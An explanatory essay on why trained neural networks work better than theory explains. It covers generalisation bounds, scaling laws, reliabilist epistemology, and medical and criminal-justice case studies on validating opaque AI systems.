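# Trusting AI Systems That Work Better Than Theory Can Explain

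## What theory explains about trained networks, and what it leaves open

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. A computer sets the weights by working through examples, so nobody writes the rules the finished network uses to tell a cat from a dog or complete a sentence. Doctors, carmakers, weather forecasters, programmers and mathematicians use such networks. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are used for an open-ended range of tasks.

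No theory fully explains why training produces systems that work, or how a given system reaches its answers. The theory gap is the difference between how well a system performs and how well anyone can explain or predict that performance. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about closing the gap, but they judge the mysteries to be arguably deeper now than one or two decades ago.

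### How training works

Training requires an architecture, a dataset, a task and an update rule. In a network that sorts photographs into ten classes, each photograph enters as a list of numbers, the colour values of its pixels. Each layer of the architecture multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear operation, such as replacing negative values with zero. The last layer produces one score per class. Because the weights start at random values, the first scores are meaningless.

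The task turns those scores into a single number, the loss, which is high when the correct class gets a low score. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the slope of the loss: how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The update rule moves each weight a small step downhill:

new weight = old weight − η × slope

The developer chooses the step size η, called the learning rate. The computer repeats the update over the whole dataset, usually many times. Language models are trained the same way, with a passage of text as the input and the next token, a word or a piece of one, as the correct answer.

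A researcher can record every weight, intermediate value and slope at every step of this loop, and Simon and colleagues point out that few sciences have that much access to what they study. In their view, the obstacle is complexity rather than hidden information. Each ingredient is simple, but together they produce a process in which millions or billions of quantities interact nonlinearly, and the data has so far been hard to describe simply.

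A person who has all the weights can reproduce any answer exactly and still be unable to say why the network gave it, because the computation is a list of multiplications, none of which corresponds to a reason. Such a network is opaque, meaning that people cannot follow its steps from input to output in terms they understand, even with full access. Simon and colleagues suggest trying to write down a formula that separates dogs from cats given only pixel values. People turned to training because writing such a formula is difficult, and it remains difficult after training has found one that works.

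"Why does it work?" runs together three questions:

- Why does training generalise? That is, why does a network that fits its training examples also perform well on cases that were not among them?
- How does one particular trained network compute its answers?
- What will that network do on new inputs?

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, note that philosophers already separate ignorance of what a model has learned from ignorance of how it came to learn it. The question most users care about is generalisation, or how the model will perform on new inputs, and it is partly independent of those two. A perfect theorem about generalisation would not make the network's steps any easier to read, and a long run of tests can support a forecast of behaviour without explaining anything. Interpretability research tries to explain how a network's internal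 parts produce its answers, but most mathematical theory has been about generalisation.

### Where the classical theory fails

A network's training error rate is an average over a sample of examples, while its true error rate is the average over all the examples the same source could supply. The training rate is an unreliable estimate of the true rate because training chooses the weights to make it small. Developers therefore measure performance on held-out data, which they keep out of training and use only for this purpose. A good held-out score is evidence that the network generalised, but it doesn't explain why. Statistical learning theory, the classical mathematics of learning from examples, is an attempt to explain it.

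Suppose training can return any one of a finite set H of classifiers, and the n training examples come independently from the same source as all future cases. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no classifier in H has a true error rate that exceeds its training error rate by more than

√( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

Here |H| is the number of classifiers in the set, and δ is the risk of an unrepresentative sample that one is willing to accept. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves a two-sided version. The argument starts with one classifier, fixed before looking at the data. Its mistakes behave like tosses of a biased coin, so the chance that its observed error rate falls short of its true rate by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). But training produces a classifier that depends on the data, so the guarantee has to hold for every candidate at once. The chance that at least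 one candidate has a misleadingly good score is at most |H| × e^(−2nε²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

A small network with one million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so ln|H| is about 22.2 million. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the fraction under the root is about 22.2 million divided by 120,000, or 185, and the bound is about 13.6. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning it guarantees nothing. Bringing it below 1 would take more than 11 million examples, and bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 1.1 billion.

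The argument fails even with the usual refinement, the VC dimension, which counts the different labellings a class of networks can produce instead of the settings of its weights. For networks built from simple on-off units, the standard upper limit on the VC dimension still grows slightly faster than the number of weights. Zhao notes that the resulting bound is informative only when there are at least about as many examples as weights, and many networks in use have far more weights than examples.

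A defender of the classical theory had a natural reply. Perhaps training never reaches most of those settings, so that the set that matters is small. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, put this to the test. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one, leaving no relation between picture and label to learn. Then they trained several standard networks without changing the training settings. If the reachable set were small, the networks should have failed to fit the nonsense. They fitted it almost perfectly:

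| Network (no added safeguards against overfitting) | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. A bigger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger collection, with about a million labels drawn at random from 1,000 categories. Training took longer than on true labels, but only by a small constant factor.

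The two networks in each row have the same architecture, number of weights and training algorithm, yet one generalises and the other does not. Any explanation based only on those things would predict the same result for both. That rules out the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels and here is near its maximum of 1. Regularisers, the usual measures against overfitting, did not account for the difference either. Switching on two of them raised the small Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, but the network achieved most of its accuracy without them.

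As Sterkenburg and colleagues recount, classical theory suggests that test error should fall and then rise as models grow. In 2019, researchers found that for several kinds of model, error falls a second time once the model is large enough to fit its training data perfectly. This does not refute the classical theorems. Sterkenburg and colleagues say that the theorems' conditions do not hold in these cases, so the theorems neither guarantee the networks' success nor rule it out.

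### Bounds that count bits instead of weights

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the field drew the wrong lesson. Another bound, also decades old, avoids the problem by giving the candidates unequal weights. Before seeing the data, one assigns each classifier h a prior weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H| in the formula. If the weights favour short descriptions, this term is roughly the compressed network's size in bits multiplied by ln 2. The term then depends on how far this one network compresses, not on how many others training might have returned.

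The same small network's raw weights fill 4 megabytes. With 60,000 examples, the bound falls below 1 only if the network compresses to less than about 22 kilobytes, nearly two hundred times smaller. A network that has found regularities in real photographs might compress that far, but one that has memorised random labels cannot, because the labels themselves take up about as much space. Compressed size can therefore distinguish the two networks, which the older measures could not do.

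Sterkenburg and colleagues object to accounts on which training tends to produce simple networks and simple networks generalise. They argue that simplicity depends on the language of description. The curves sin(αx) have a single adjustable number and look very simple, yet by varying α one can match any labelling of suitably placed points, however many there are. Their complaint is that these accounts rely on the word "simple" where earlier theory had a theorem. Wilson's bound is a theorem, and it applies to a single network provided that one fixes the code in advance, so the objection does not weaken the bound as a certificate. The objection has more force against the claim that the bound explains success, because the bound does not show why training on natural data should end at a compressible network at all.

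These bounds have improved quickly as certificates. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, but only by compressing the models so much that they produced poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) used tokens instead of whole documents as data points. Having many more data points allowed less compression and extended the bounds to models that people deploy, up to LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights.

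*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) bounds the gap between a language model's training loss and its expected loss. For a typical model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the gap is at most about 1.8 nats per token. Training loss is typically about 2 nats, which is about as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens. The expected loss is therefore guaranteed to be at most about 3.8 nats, like a choice among 45 tokens. This guarantee is loose, but it is well below the roughly 11 nats that blind guessing would score.

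Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, tightened this bound by compressing the training process instead of the finished weights. A "student" model generates candidate training samples from a shared random seed, and a "teacher" model picks which ones the student trains on. Anyone who knows the seed and the list of picks can rebuild the student, so the list is a compressed copy of it. The list takes up bits only where teacher and student disagree. The compressed copy comes to nearly one bit per weight, and the bound gets tighter as models grow. However, the bound covers only the student, not the teacher it imitates. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) is among the latest work on such bounds.

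Finzi and colleagues give evidence that a trained model contains little information compared with its data, but their argument does not explain why. Sterkenburg and colleagues press this point, and Finzi and colleagues concede it.

### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues think the explanation will look more like physics than statistics, and they propose calling it "learning mechanics". They base their case on five bodies of work.

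The oldest line of theory studies simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly. For example, removing the nonlinear operations from a deep network makes the equations of training simple enough to solve. In the solutions, the network learns the strongest patterns in the data first and the weaker ones later. Real networks often behave similarly.

A related strategy is to let some quantity, such as layer width, go to infinity. Very wide networks have two regimes. In the "lazy" regime, the internal features barely change during training, while in the "rich" regime they adapt to the data. Which regime applies depends on the initial scale of the weights and outputs. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, complains that theorems from idealised limits rarely yield testable predictions about real models, but also cites a counterexample in which researchers compared the lazy-regime formula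 with real image networks and found that it tracks the early part of training.

Other researchers start from measurement and look for regularities, and their best-known result is the neural scaling law. For a given family of language models, the loss on new text follows

R(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. Developers estimate the constants from smaller training runs and extrapolate. Finzi and colleagues use a published estimate of 0.37 for β. At that value, ten times as much data divides the last term by about 2.3, and halving the term takes about 6.5 times as much data.

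The law also helps decide how to divide compute between weights and data. Training compute grows roughly as N times D, and α and β are similar, so the best use of a hundred times more compute is about ten times the weights and ten times the data. In practice, this means about 20 tokens per weight. Nobody can yet derive the exponents from the properties of the data and the architecture, so the law, like Kepler's laws before Newton, predicts well but remains unexplained. It also predicts only the loss, and researchers dispute whether anyone can forecast particular abilities from it.

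Theory's clearest practical success is in helping developers choose settings before training, above all the learning rate. Testing many learning rates on a huge model costs too much. Under the usual conventions, the best rate falls as networks get wider, so a value that suits a small model is too high for a large one. Theorists wrote the learning rate and the scale of the initial weights each as a constant multiplied by a power of the width, and asked which powers keep training well behaved as the width goes to infinity. The workable choices fall into the two regimes described above, lazy and rich. The recipe for the rich regime, μP ("maximal update parameterisation"), keeps the best learning rate nearly constant across widths, so a developer can tune it on a small model and use the same value for a large one. The proof covers only the infinite limit, and theorists can only partly explain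 why the recipe works so well at ordinary widths.

The remaining work collects behaviour that recurs across very different systems. For example, image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. As language models and vision models get larger, they seem to represent things in increasingly similar ways, although recent work shows that this finding depends heavily on how one measures similarity. If such regularities hold up, a theory could ignore much of the detail of any one system.

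Simon and colleagues answer several objections to seeking a theory of trained networks. Some critics say that decades of effort have produced no theory. Simon and colleagues reply that the systems worth explaining are recent, that many more people now work on the problem, and that major sciences usually took decades too. Critics also say that the solvable cases are primitive compared with a language model. Simon and colleagues agree, but point to "local" theories, such as μP, that help with large models without explaining them.

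Another objection is that equations about weights cannot capture high-level behaviour, which is what matters. The authors compare their subject to physics, interpretability to biology and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology, and expect to need all three. Some critics want a theory of data instead, but the authors want both.

The last objection is that AI will understand itself before people do. The authors think it more likely that people working with AI will make the breakthroughs. Rapid AI progress could weaken this reply more than any of their others, and Qiu and colleagues already credit GPT-5.5 with help on some of their calculations. But the authors also argue that people who want to oversee AI systems need a theory they can read, whether people or AI discover it first.

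### Averages and single decisions

Even a mature learning mechanics would not give many users what they want. Simon and colleagues say the emerging theory describes coarse aggregate quantities and favours accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. They compare it with the theory of gases, which predicts the pressure in a vessel without tracking individual molecules. That is enough for gases, but a patient cares about the result of their own scan.

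A network's average accuracy reveals very little about which images it gets wrong. The best small Inception network in the random-label study had a test accuracy of 89.31%, so it was wrong on about 11% of photographs. Because each of the ten classes makes up a tenth of the collection, a network that misclassified every cat and almost nothing else would have the same accuracy. A law that predicted that accuracy exactly would not be enough to distinguish the two networks.

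The bounds share this limit. They are worst-case results in the sense that they hold for any source of data, but they bound only an average. Finzi and colleagues bound the average loss on the next token, given the contexts in the training text. They say their bound does not extend to whole passages or to the quality of what a model writes.

All these guarantees also assume that future cases resemble the training data. According to Zhao, classical bounds do not address inputs that an adversary has altered on purpose, or distribution shift, a difference between the cases on which developers tested a system and the cases it meets in use. When a hospital buys a different make of scanner, for example, the formulas above no longer cover the network that reads its images.

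## Arguments from philosophy and from earlier technologies

No theorem covers how the network performs with the hospital's new scanner, but the doctors can still count how often the network's readings are correct. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs, even if nobody can explain how. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, illustrate the view with an expert and a novice bird-watcher who both identify a bird correctly. The expert's belief is justified even though the expert can't describe how they reached it, while the novice's is not, because the novice guessed. Smart and colleagues think that people who rely on machine learning are mostly reliabilists without saying so.

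### Medicine without mechanisms

The philosopher Alex John London made a similar case for medical AI in 2019. He begins with the reasonable-sounding demand that a doctor who consults an expert, human or machine, should be able to get reasons for the advice that are based on medical principles.

Structural engineers can meet that demand. They know which properties of the site and the materials affect a bridge, and they can calculate how a design will behave under load accurately enough for practical purposes. London argues that they can do this because the theory of bridges is nearly complete. Medicine has no such theory. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, note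 that other writers also cite penicillin and the painkiller acetaminophen.

London then argues that a plausible explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible made cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene supplements early because, among people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took the supplements developed cancer and died at higher rates. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved.

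London concludes that where causal knowledge is poor, careful testing is a better ground for trust than an explanation. Suppose 1,000 of the people screened have a disease, and an opaque system finds 930 of them while a simpler one finds 900, with the same number of false alarms. Rejecting the more accurate system because it is opaque would leave 30 more cases undetected. London argues that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for such losses.

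The argument applies only to fields with weak theory, so it does not justify replacing an engineer's calculations with an opaque network. The history of radical mastectomy is also as much a reason to distrust untested practice as to distrust theory, because controlled comparisons, not surgeons' experience, refuted the idea behind it. London therefore recommends that regulators limit each system to specific tasks on which someone has shown it to be accurate. Developers should test it on data from varied settings and compare it with standard care in prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Audits should continue after the trials.

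Doctors who prescribed aspirin did not know how the drug acted on the body, but doctors who use a network also do not know how the network itself works. London replies that knowing how the network works would help less than people expect. In one study, a model associated a negative cocaine test with a higher chance of returning to hospital. A doctor who learns this still does not know what causes readmission or how to prevent it.

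### Steam engines and alchemy

Engineers have made the same kind of argument from older machines. In a 2017 award speech at a machine learning conference, the researcher Ali Rahimi compared the field to alchemy because it relied more and more on tricks that worked well but were poorly understood. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called the comparison insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He pointed out that the telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He argued that theorists take up a complicated phenomenon only once it has practical importance. He also said that waiting for theory can set a field back, as when researchers abandoned neural networks for over ten years, partly because nobody could guarantee that training would converge, even though it worked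 in practice.

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical approaches are important and speed the field up. He said he was asking for simple experiments and simple theorems, so that newcomers could learn what experts like LeCun know by intuition. He and LeCun therefore disagreed more about manners and teaching than about history.

LeCun's list of earlier technologies shows that a technology can work before anyone has a theory of it. The list is poor evidence that any particular unexplained machine works, because it contains only successes. It leaves out failures such as the alchemists' attempts to turn lead into gold, although alchemists did make useful discoveries.

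The technologies that succeeded also caused harm. Steam boilers exploded throughout the nineteenth century, and when those of the steamboat Sultana burst in 1865, more than a thousand people died. That was four decades after Sadi Carnot founded the theory of heat engines. Carnot's theory concerns how much work an engine can get out of heat, not when a riveted boiler plate will fail. Making a machine safe may require a different theory from the one that explains why it runs. A wrong diagnosis, unlike a boiler explosion, can also go unnoticed for years.

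Cryptography is a less comforting precedent. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, likens cryptography before its modern theory to alchemy. A cipher can look secure for a long time only because no capable opponent has attacked it. Past success is therefore weak evidence when someone may later search for cases that fail.

### Computational reliabilism

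Philosophers have tried to say more exactly when a record of success is enough to justify trust. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) discussed computer simulations, which carry out too many steps for a person to check. They proposed that scientists may still trust the results if the simulation is a reliable process, and named four sources of evidence of reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge.

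Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends this "computational reliabilism" to machine learning. By his definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system produced it. A system is reliable if its outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. Durán treats reliability as a propensity, meaning that the system would usually be right over an appropriate range of cases, including ones that have not come up yet. A good past record is evidence of that propensity but is not the same thing.

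Reliabilism in its plain form has a practical drawback. A network could be reliable without anyone having reason to think so, and a hospital needs a reason before it buys one. Durán's answer is a set of reliability indicators, which people can check without tracing the computation. There are three types:

- **Technical performance** covers error rates, validation, the handling of data and the use of methods with a good history. Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses because of software errors, did badly here: its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, and its error messages were cryptic.
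- **Computer-based scientific practice** covers how far the system draws on established concepts, theories and expertise. Durán's example is BenevolentAI, which linked data on diseases, genes and drugs. Researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19.
- **Social construction of reliability** covers whether other researchers replicate, dispute and eventually accept the results. After the baricitinib announcement, other scientists warned that the drug could weaken some patients' defences against viruses. The team accepted limits on when to rely on the system's advice, and further laboratory tests supported the original finding.

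Durán concedes that he does not say how many indicators a system needs or what to do when they conflict. The second type of indicator is also hard to apply to neural networks, because developers usually build very little scientific theory into them. Durán allows that people may still believe the output of such a system once experts have checked it against what they know and, for a drug, once clinical trials have shown its value. In those cases, most of the justification comes from the checking.

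Durán compares his indicators to the reasons for trusting a microscope, which include the optical laws behind its design, the skill of the user and a community that can dispute the user's reports. Duede argues that deep learning systems resemble both instruments and experts, but that trust in them does not reduce to trust in either. The comparison with instruments is incomplete because optics explains why a microscope's image should be believed, and no theory yet does that for a trained network's output.

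### A network that seemed to recognise criminals

Durán tests his account on a network that supposedly distinguished criminals from other people by their faces. Wu and Zhang (2016), who built the network and defend it in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, used ID photographs of 1,856 Chinese men, 730 of whom they labelled as criminals. Their standard image network had an average accuracy of 89.51% on held-out photographs. Durán gives the figure as about 95%, but that is the AUC, a different measure. An AUC of 0.954 means that the network scores a randomly chosen criminal higher than a randomly chosen non-criminal 95.4% of the time.

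To rule out overfitting, Wu and Zhang repeated the experiment with randomly assigned labels, and accuracy fell to 48%. This check could not have exposed the problem critics later found, because no classifier can predict random labels on photographs it has not seen, as Zhang and colleagues' random-label networks also showed. The result would have been the same whatever the network had learned from the real labels.

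Critics objected that the pictures of criminals came from police sources, while the researchers had collected the others from the internet. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, point out that any consistent difference between the two sources matches the labels perfectly, so a network can score well by recognising the source. They found the same flaw in a later study by other researchers that reported 97% accuracy. Every "criminal" picture in that study was a scan of a printed mugshot, and every other picture was a photograph of a live person.

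Wu and Zhang had tried to remove traces of particular cameras by adding visible noise to the pictures, and the network was still right 76.88% of the time. But smiles were still visible through the noise. Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*, a case study from a course on misleading uses of data, noted that the groups differed in the curve of the upper lip and the angle between the nose and the corners of the mouth. Smiling changes both, and people tend to smile in pictures for company websites. Wu and Zhang replied that they had controlled for smiles, though not for fainter expressions, and that their Chinese colleagues saw the non-criminals as more relaxed, not as smiling. They also admitted that treating court convictions as the truth about who is a criminal had been a serious oversight.

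Bowyer and colleagues also argue that better photographs could not have made the project work. They imagine pictures of one man before he ever thinks of committing a crime, after he plans one, after he commits it, after his conviction and after his release. Unless he was a born criminal, his label has to change somewhere in the series, even if his face stays the same.

Durán concludes that the network performed well technically but had no connection to what researchers know about crime, so accuracy is not enough for reliability. A reliabilist can describe the failure more simply by saying that the network was accurate on one collection of photographs and nobody had shown that it would be accurate on any other.

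The case also bears on whether anyone needs to look inside a network. The critics at Calling Bullshit stress that they examined only the data, not the details of the algorithms. But they got the idea about smiling from Wu and Zhang's own analysis of which facial measurements differed, and that analysis partly explains the result. Durán argues that the workings of a network cannot justify its output, because that would mean justifying an answer by the same functions that computed it. Even if he is right, an explanation can give people a reason to withdraw their trust.

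### Reliable on which cases?

A system is only ever reliable on some class of cases, and Wu and Zhang provided a good illustration of this in their own defence. They assumed that the network flags 89% of criminals and 7% of other men, and that 0.36% of men are criminals. Out of 100,000 men, the network would then flag about 320 of the 360 criminals and about 6,975 of the 99,640 others. The chance that a flagged man is a criminal is

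(0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 4.39%

In Wu and Zhang's collection, where 39% of the men were labelled criminals, about 89% of flags would be correct at the same error rates. Wu and Zhang offered the calculation to calm fears about their work and opposed any practical use of it.

Across the whole population, the network would still classify about 93% of men correctly, because it clears most of the innocent. But when it flags a man as a criminal, it is right only 4% of the time. Whether the belief that a flagged man is a criminal comes from a reliable process therefore depends on whether the process is "classifying men" or "flagging men". Philosophers call this the generality problem. One can describe the process behind any belief more broadly or more narrowly, and reliabilism alone provides no rule for choosing between the descriptions. In practice, the decision at hand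 often determines which description to use, since a police officer who acts on flags needs to know how often flags are correct. But someone still has to make that choice, and readers who see only a headline accuracy figure can miss it.

The cases a system handles can also change after testing. Smart and colleagues mention dragonflies, which find water by the polarised light it reflects. Oil polarises light even more strongly, so dragonflies land in pools of oil and get stuck. Durán cites Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for advising on cancer treatment. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its advice matched or came close to what local doctors thought best. This disagreement was a reason not to rely on the system's American reputation, though it didn't prove the advice wrong. Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally, and Smart and colleagues advise users to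 keep checking that a model still fits the population it serves.

Counting correct answers also treats all errors alike. Durán credits the philosopher Paul Humphreys with the problem of errors that are too rare to affect the statistics but serious when they happen. A system that is right 999 times in 1,000 may be excellent for sorting holiday photographs but unacceptable for setting a radiation dose. Users can weigh errors by the harm they do, but they are then applying a different standard from "usually true".

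### A drug does not adapt to its trial

The comparison with aspirin has another weakness. A drug company chooses molecules, doses and outcome measures with success in mind, but the way doctors record results does not change the molecule. Training, however, fits a network to the recorded labels, and the network can come to rely on any pattern that predicts them, including the source of a photograph. If the test data share the flaws of the training data, a high score is weaker evidence for a network than a good trial result is for a drug. Developers' choices can make this worse. Durán notes that they select settings such as the number of layers partly to raise measured accuracy, and that without outside standards they can manufacture a high figure fairly easily.

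In a randomised trial, researchers assign the drug at random, so a large difference between the groups is good evidence that the drug caused it. But a test on held-out data measures only how often a network's outputs match the labels.

A defender of London can reply that researchers can test a network like a drug. Developers can freeze the weights, and researchers can then randomise new patients to care with or without the system. The weights cannot have adapted to these patients, and the trial measures the effect of using the system. This is close to what London recommends. The reply is convincing for a fixed system in a fresh trial, but less so when developers keep revising a system against the same test or release new versions faster than anyone can run trials.

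### The pneumonia model

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues discussed a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. The records showed that pattern because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra care kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the score to decide who could go home would have denied asthmatic patients the treatment that had lowered their scores. Caruana's team preferred less accurate, transparent models in which they could correct the weight given to asthma.

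London disputes the common view that this case proves medical AI must be interpretable. He says the network correctly predicted who dies under current practice, which is the question its data could answer, but hospitals should not use its score to judge who would die without treatment. His remedy is to state what each system is for and to test it on exactly that decision. Durán similarly argues that the network passed on technical performance and scientific practice, but that doctors had assumed its predictions used the same level of care for every patient as a baseline.

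London's remedy works only if somebody notices that the two questions differ. Held-out records from the same hospitals would have confirmed that asthmatic patients did well. A trial in which doctors acted on the score would have exposed the mistake, but patients might have died. Seeing that a model treats asthma as protective is a much safer way to find out. The case shows that an explanation can reveal a bad use of a system before anyone is hurt, though it does not show that trust always requires one.

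### What the people affected are owed

Smart and colleagues accept reliabilism as an account of when to believe a model's output, but they deny that it justifies acting on that output when the decision can change someone's life. Their main example is COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely prisoners are to reoffend and informs decisions about release. A prisoner cannot tell the model about extenuating circumstances. The score reflects how often people in a large group are arrested again, and it cannot explain why this particular person would be. Smart and colleagues argue that such decisions must be open to challenge and that a person must be accountable for them, and an accurate black box meets neither requirement.

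They propose surrounding the model with human procedures, which they call a moral "wrapper". A court could let prisoners dispute the data and add new facts, and could name an official responsible for the outcome. None of this requires anyone to explain the network, so the objection does not undermine reliabilism about belief. But the wrapper helps only if officials are willing to overrule the score, and a prisoner will struggle to rebut a score when nobody can say which facts produced it.

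London would protect people mainly through regulation that confines each system to uses where someone has shown it to work. That protects patients as a group but does not give individual patients a hearing. The lack of a hearing probably matters less in diagnosis, where doctor and patient both want the correct answer, than in criminal justice, where the state imposes the decision.

### Why clinicians may want interpretable systems

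Hatherley and colleagues respond to London by appealing, as he does, to the welfare of patients. A diagnosis helps only if a doctor acts on it properly, and better accuracy does not guarantee that. They cite research on "algorithmic aversion", in which people reject advice from an algorithm even after seeing it perform well. Experts are especially prone to this aversion, as are people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake or who find it opaque.

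An invented example shows how this could reverse London's conclusion. Suppose doctors alone are right 80% of the time. An opaque system is right 92% of the time, but doctors follow it in only half of cases. A simpler system is right 90% of the time, and doctors follow it in 80% of cases. If doctors' decisions to follow a system are unrelated to whether it is correct, they are right 86% of the time with the opaque system and 88% with the simpler one. Hatherley and colleagues add that even if the doctors' preference is only a prejudice, designers have reason to respect it so that hospitals use the systems at all.

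Accuracy may also matter less for some tasks. In a study that Hatherley and colleagues describe, some pathologists wanted AI only to point out suspicious regions of an image, which they would then judge themselves. For that purpose, understanding why the system marked a region could matter more than a few points of accuracy. Patients may see things differently, since participants in citizens' juries were less inclined to put explanations ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

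Hatherley and colleagues also question whether the choice is always necessary. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that simple models often match deep networks on structured data such as medical records. Where that is true, the 30 extra missed cases in the screening example do not arise. Hatherley and colleagues are less hopeful about methods that add an explanation to an opaque system afterwards, because such explanations are approximate and often incomplete. Explaining why a system reached a conclusion also does not necessarily show that the conclusion is good. Experiments can test whether explanations help users.

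The two sides are closer than the phrase "lethal prejudice" suggests. Both judge a system by what happens to patients, though London objects to a blanket preference for simple models and Hatherley and colleagues to one for accurate models. Hatherley and colleagues are in effect applying the reliabilist standard to the doctor and the system together. If the pair does better with an interpretable system, that is a reason to choose it, and measuring how patients fare under each kind of system would show whether it does.

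## Controlled trials and tests on held-out data

People can measure how often a system is right without understanding how it works. Counting correct answers on held-out cases works the same way for a network with a trillion weights, a ten-line formula or a doctor.

Suppose a system gets 950 of 1,000 held-out cases right, so its accuracy is 95%. If the cases are independent random draws from the cases it will meet in use, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is

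1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014

or about 1.4 percentage points. The number of weights does not appear in this formula. The classical bound, which was useless for large networks on their training data, also works here. The developers settle on one classifier before anyone looks at the test cases, so |H|, the number of candidates, is 1 and ln|H| is 0. With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the bound guarantees that the true error rate is at most 3.9 points above the measured one.

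The guarantee weakens when developers use the test to choose between systems. If they fix 1,000 versions in advance, test them all and keep the best, |H| is 1,000 and the bound widens to about 7 points. But developers usually look at one version's score before they design the next, so the list of versions is not fixed in advance and the formula does not apply as it stands. Careful developers therefore keep a final set of cases that they use only once.

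### When the mix of cases changes

These calculations need no theory of the system, but they do assume that the test cases come from the same source as the cases in use. Suppose 90% of the test cases are typical and the system gets 98% of them right. The other 10% belong to a subgroup, perhaps patients scanned on an older machine, and the system gets 68% of those right. Its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%

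At a clinic where the subgroup makes up half the patients, it is

0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 68% = 83%

The system is the same, but its error rate has more than tripled, from 5% to 17%. The margin of 1.4 points didn't cover this increase because it includes only random sampling error, not the error from sampling the wrong population.

If the developers report accuracy for each subgroup, the clinic can recalculate the overall accuracy for its own mix of patients. The estimates for small groups will be rough. With 68 correct answers out of 100, for example, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. The recalculation also works only if the test included the relevant subgroups. Even with the right subgroups, 1,000 cases are too few to measure an error that happens once in 10,000.

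### Epic's sepsis model

Hundreds of hospitals used a model from Epic, a large American supplier of health record software, to score patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, meaning a test by people other than the developer on patients from somewhere else. The model's AUC was 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays. At the alert threshold they examined, it raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), and about one in eight of those alerts was correct. It caught 843 of the 2,552 stays in which patients developed sepsis and missed the other two-thirds.

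Wong's team tested the model on different patients and also defined sepsis differently from Epic. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it. In 2022, the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins and started advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

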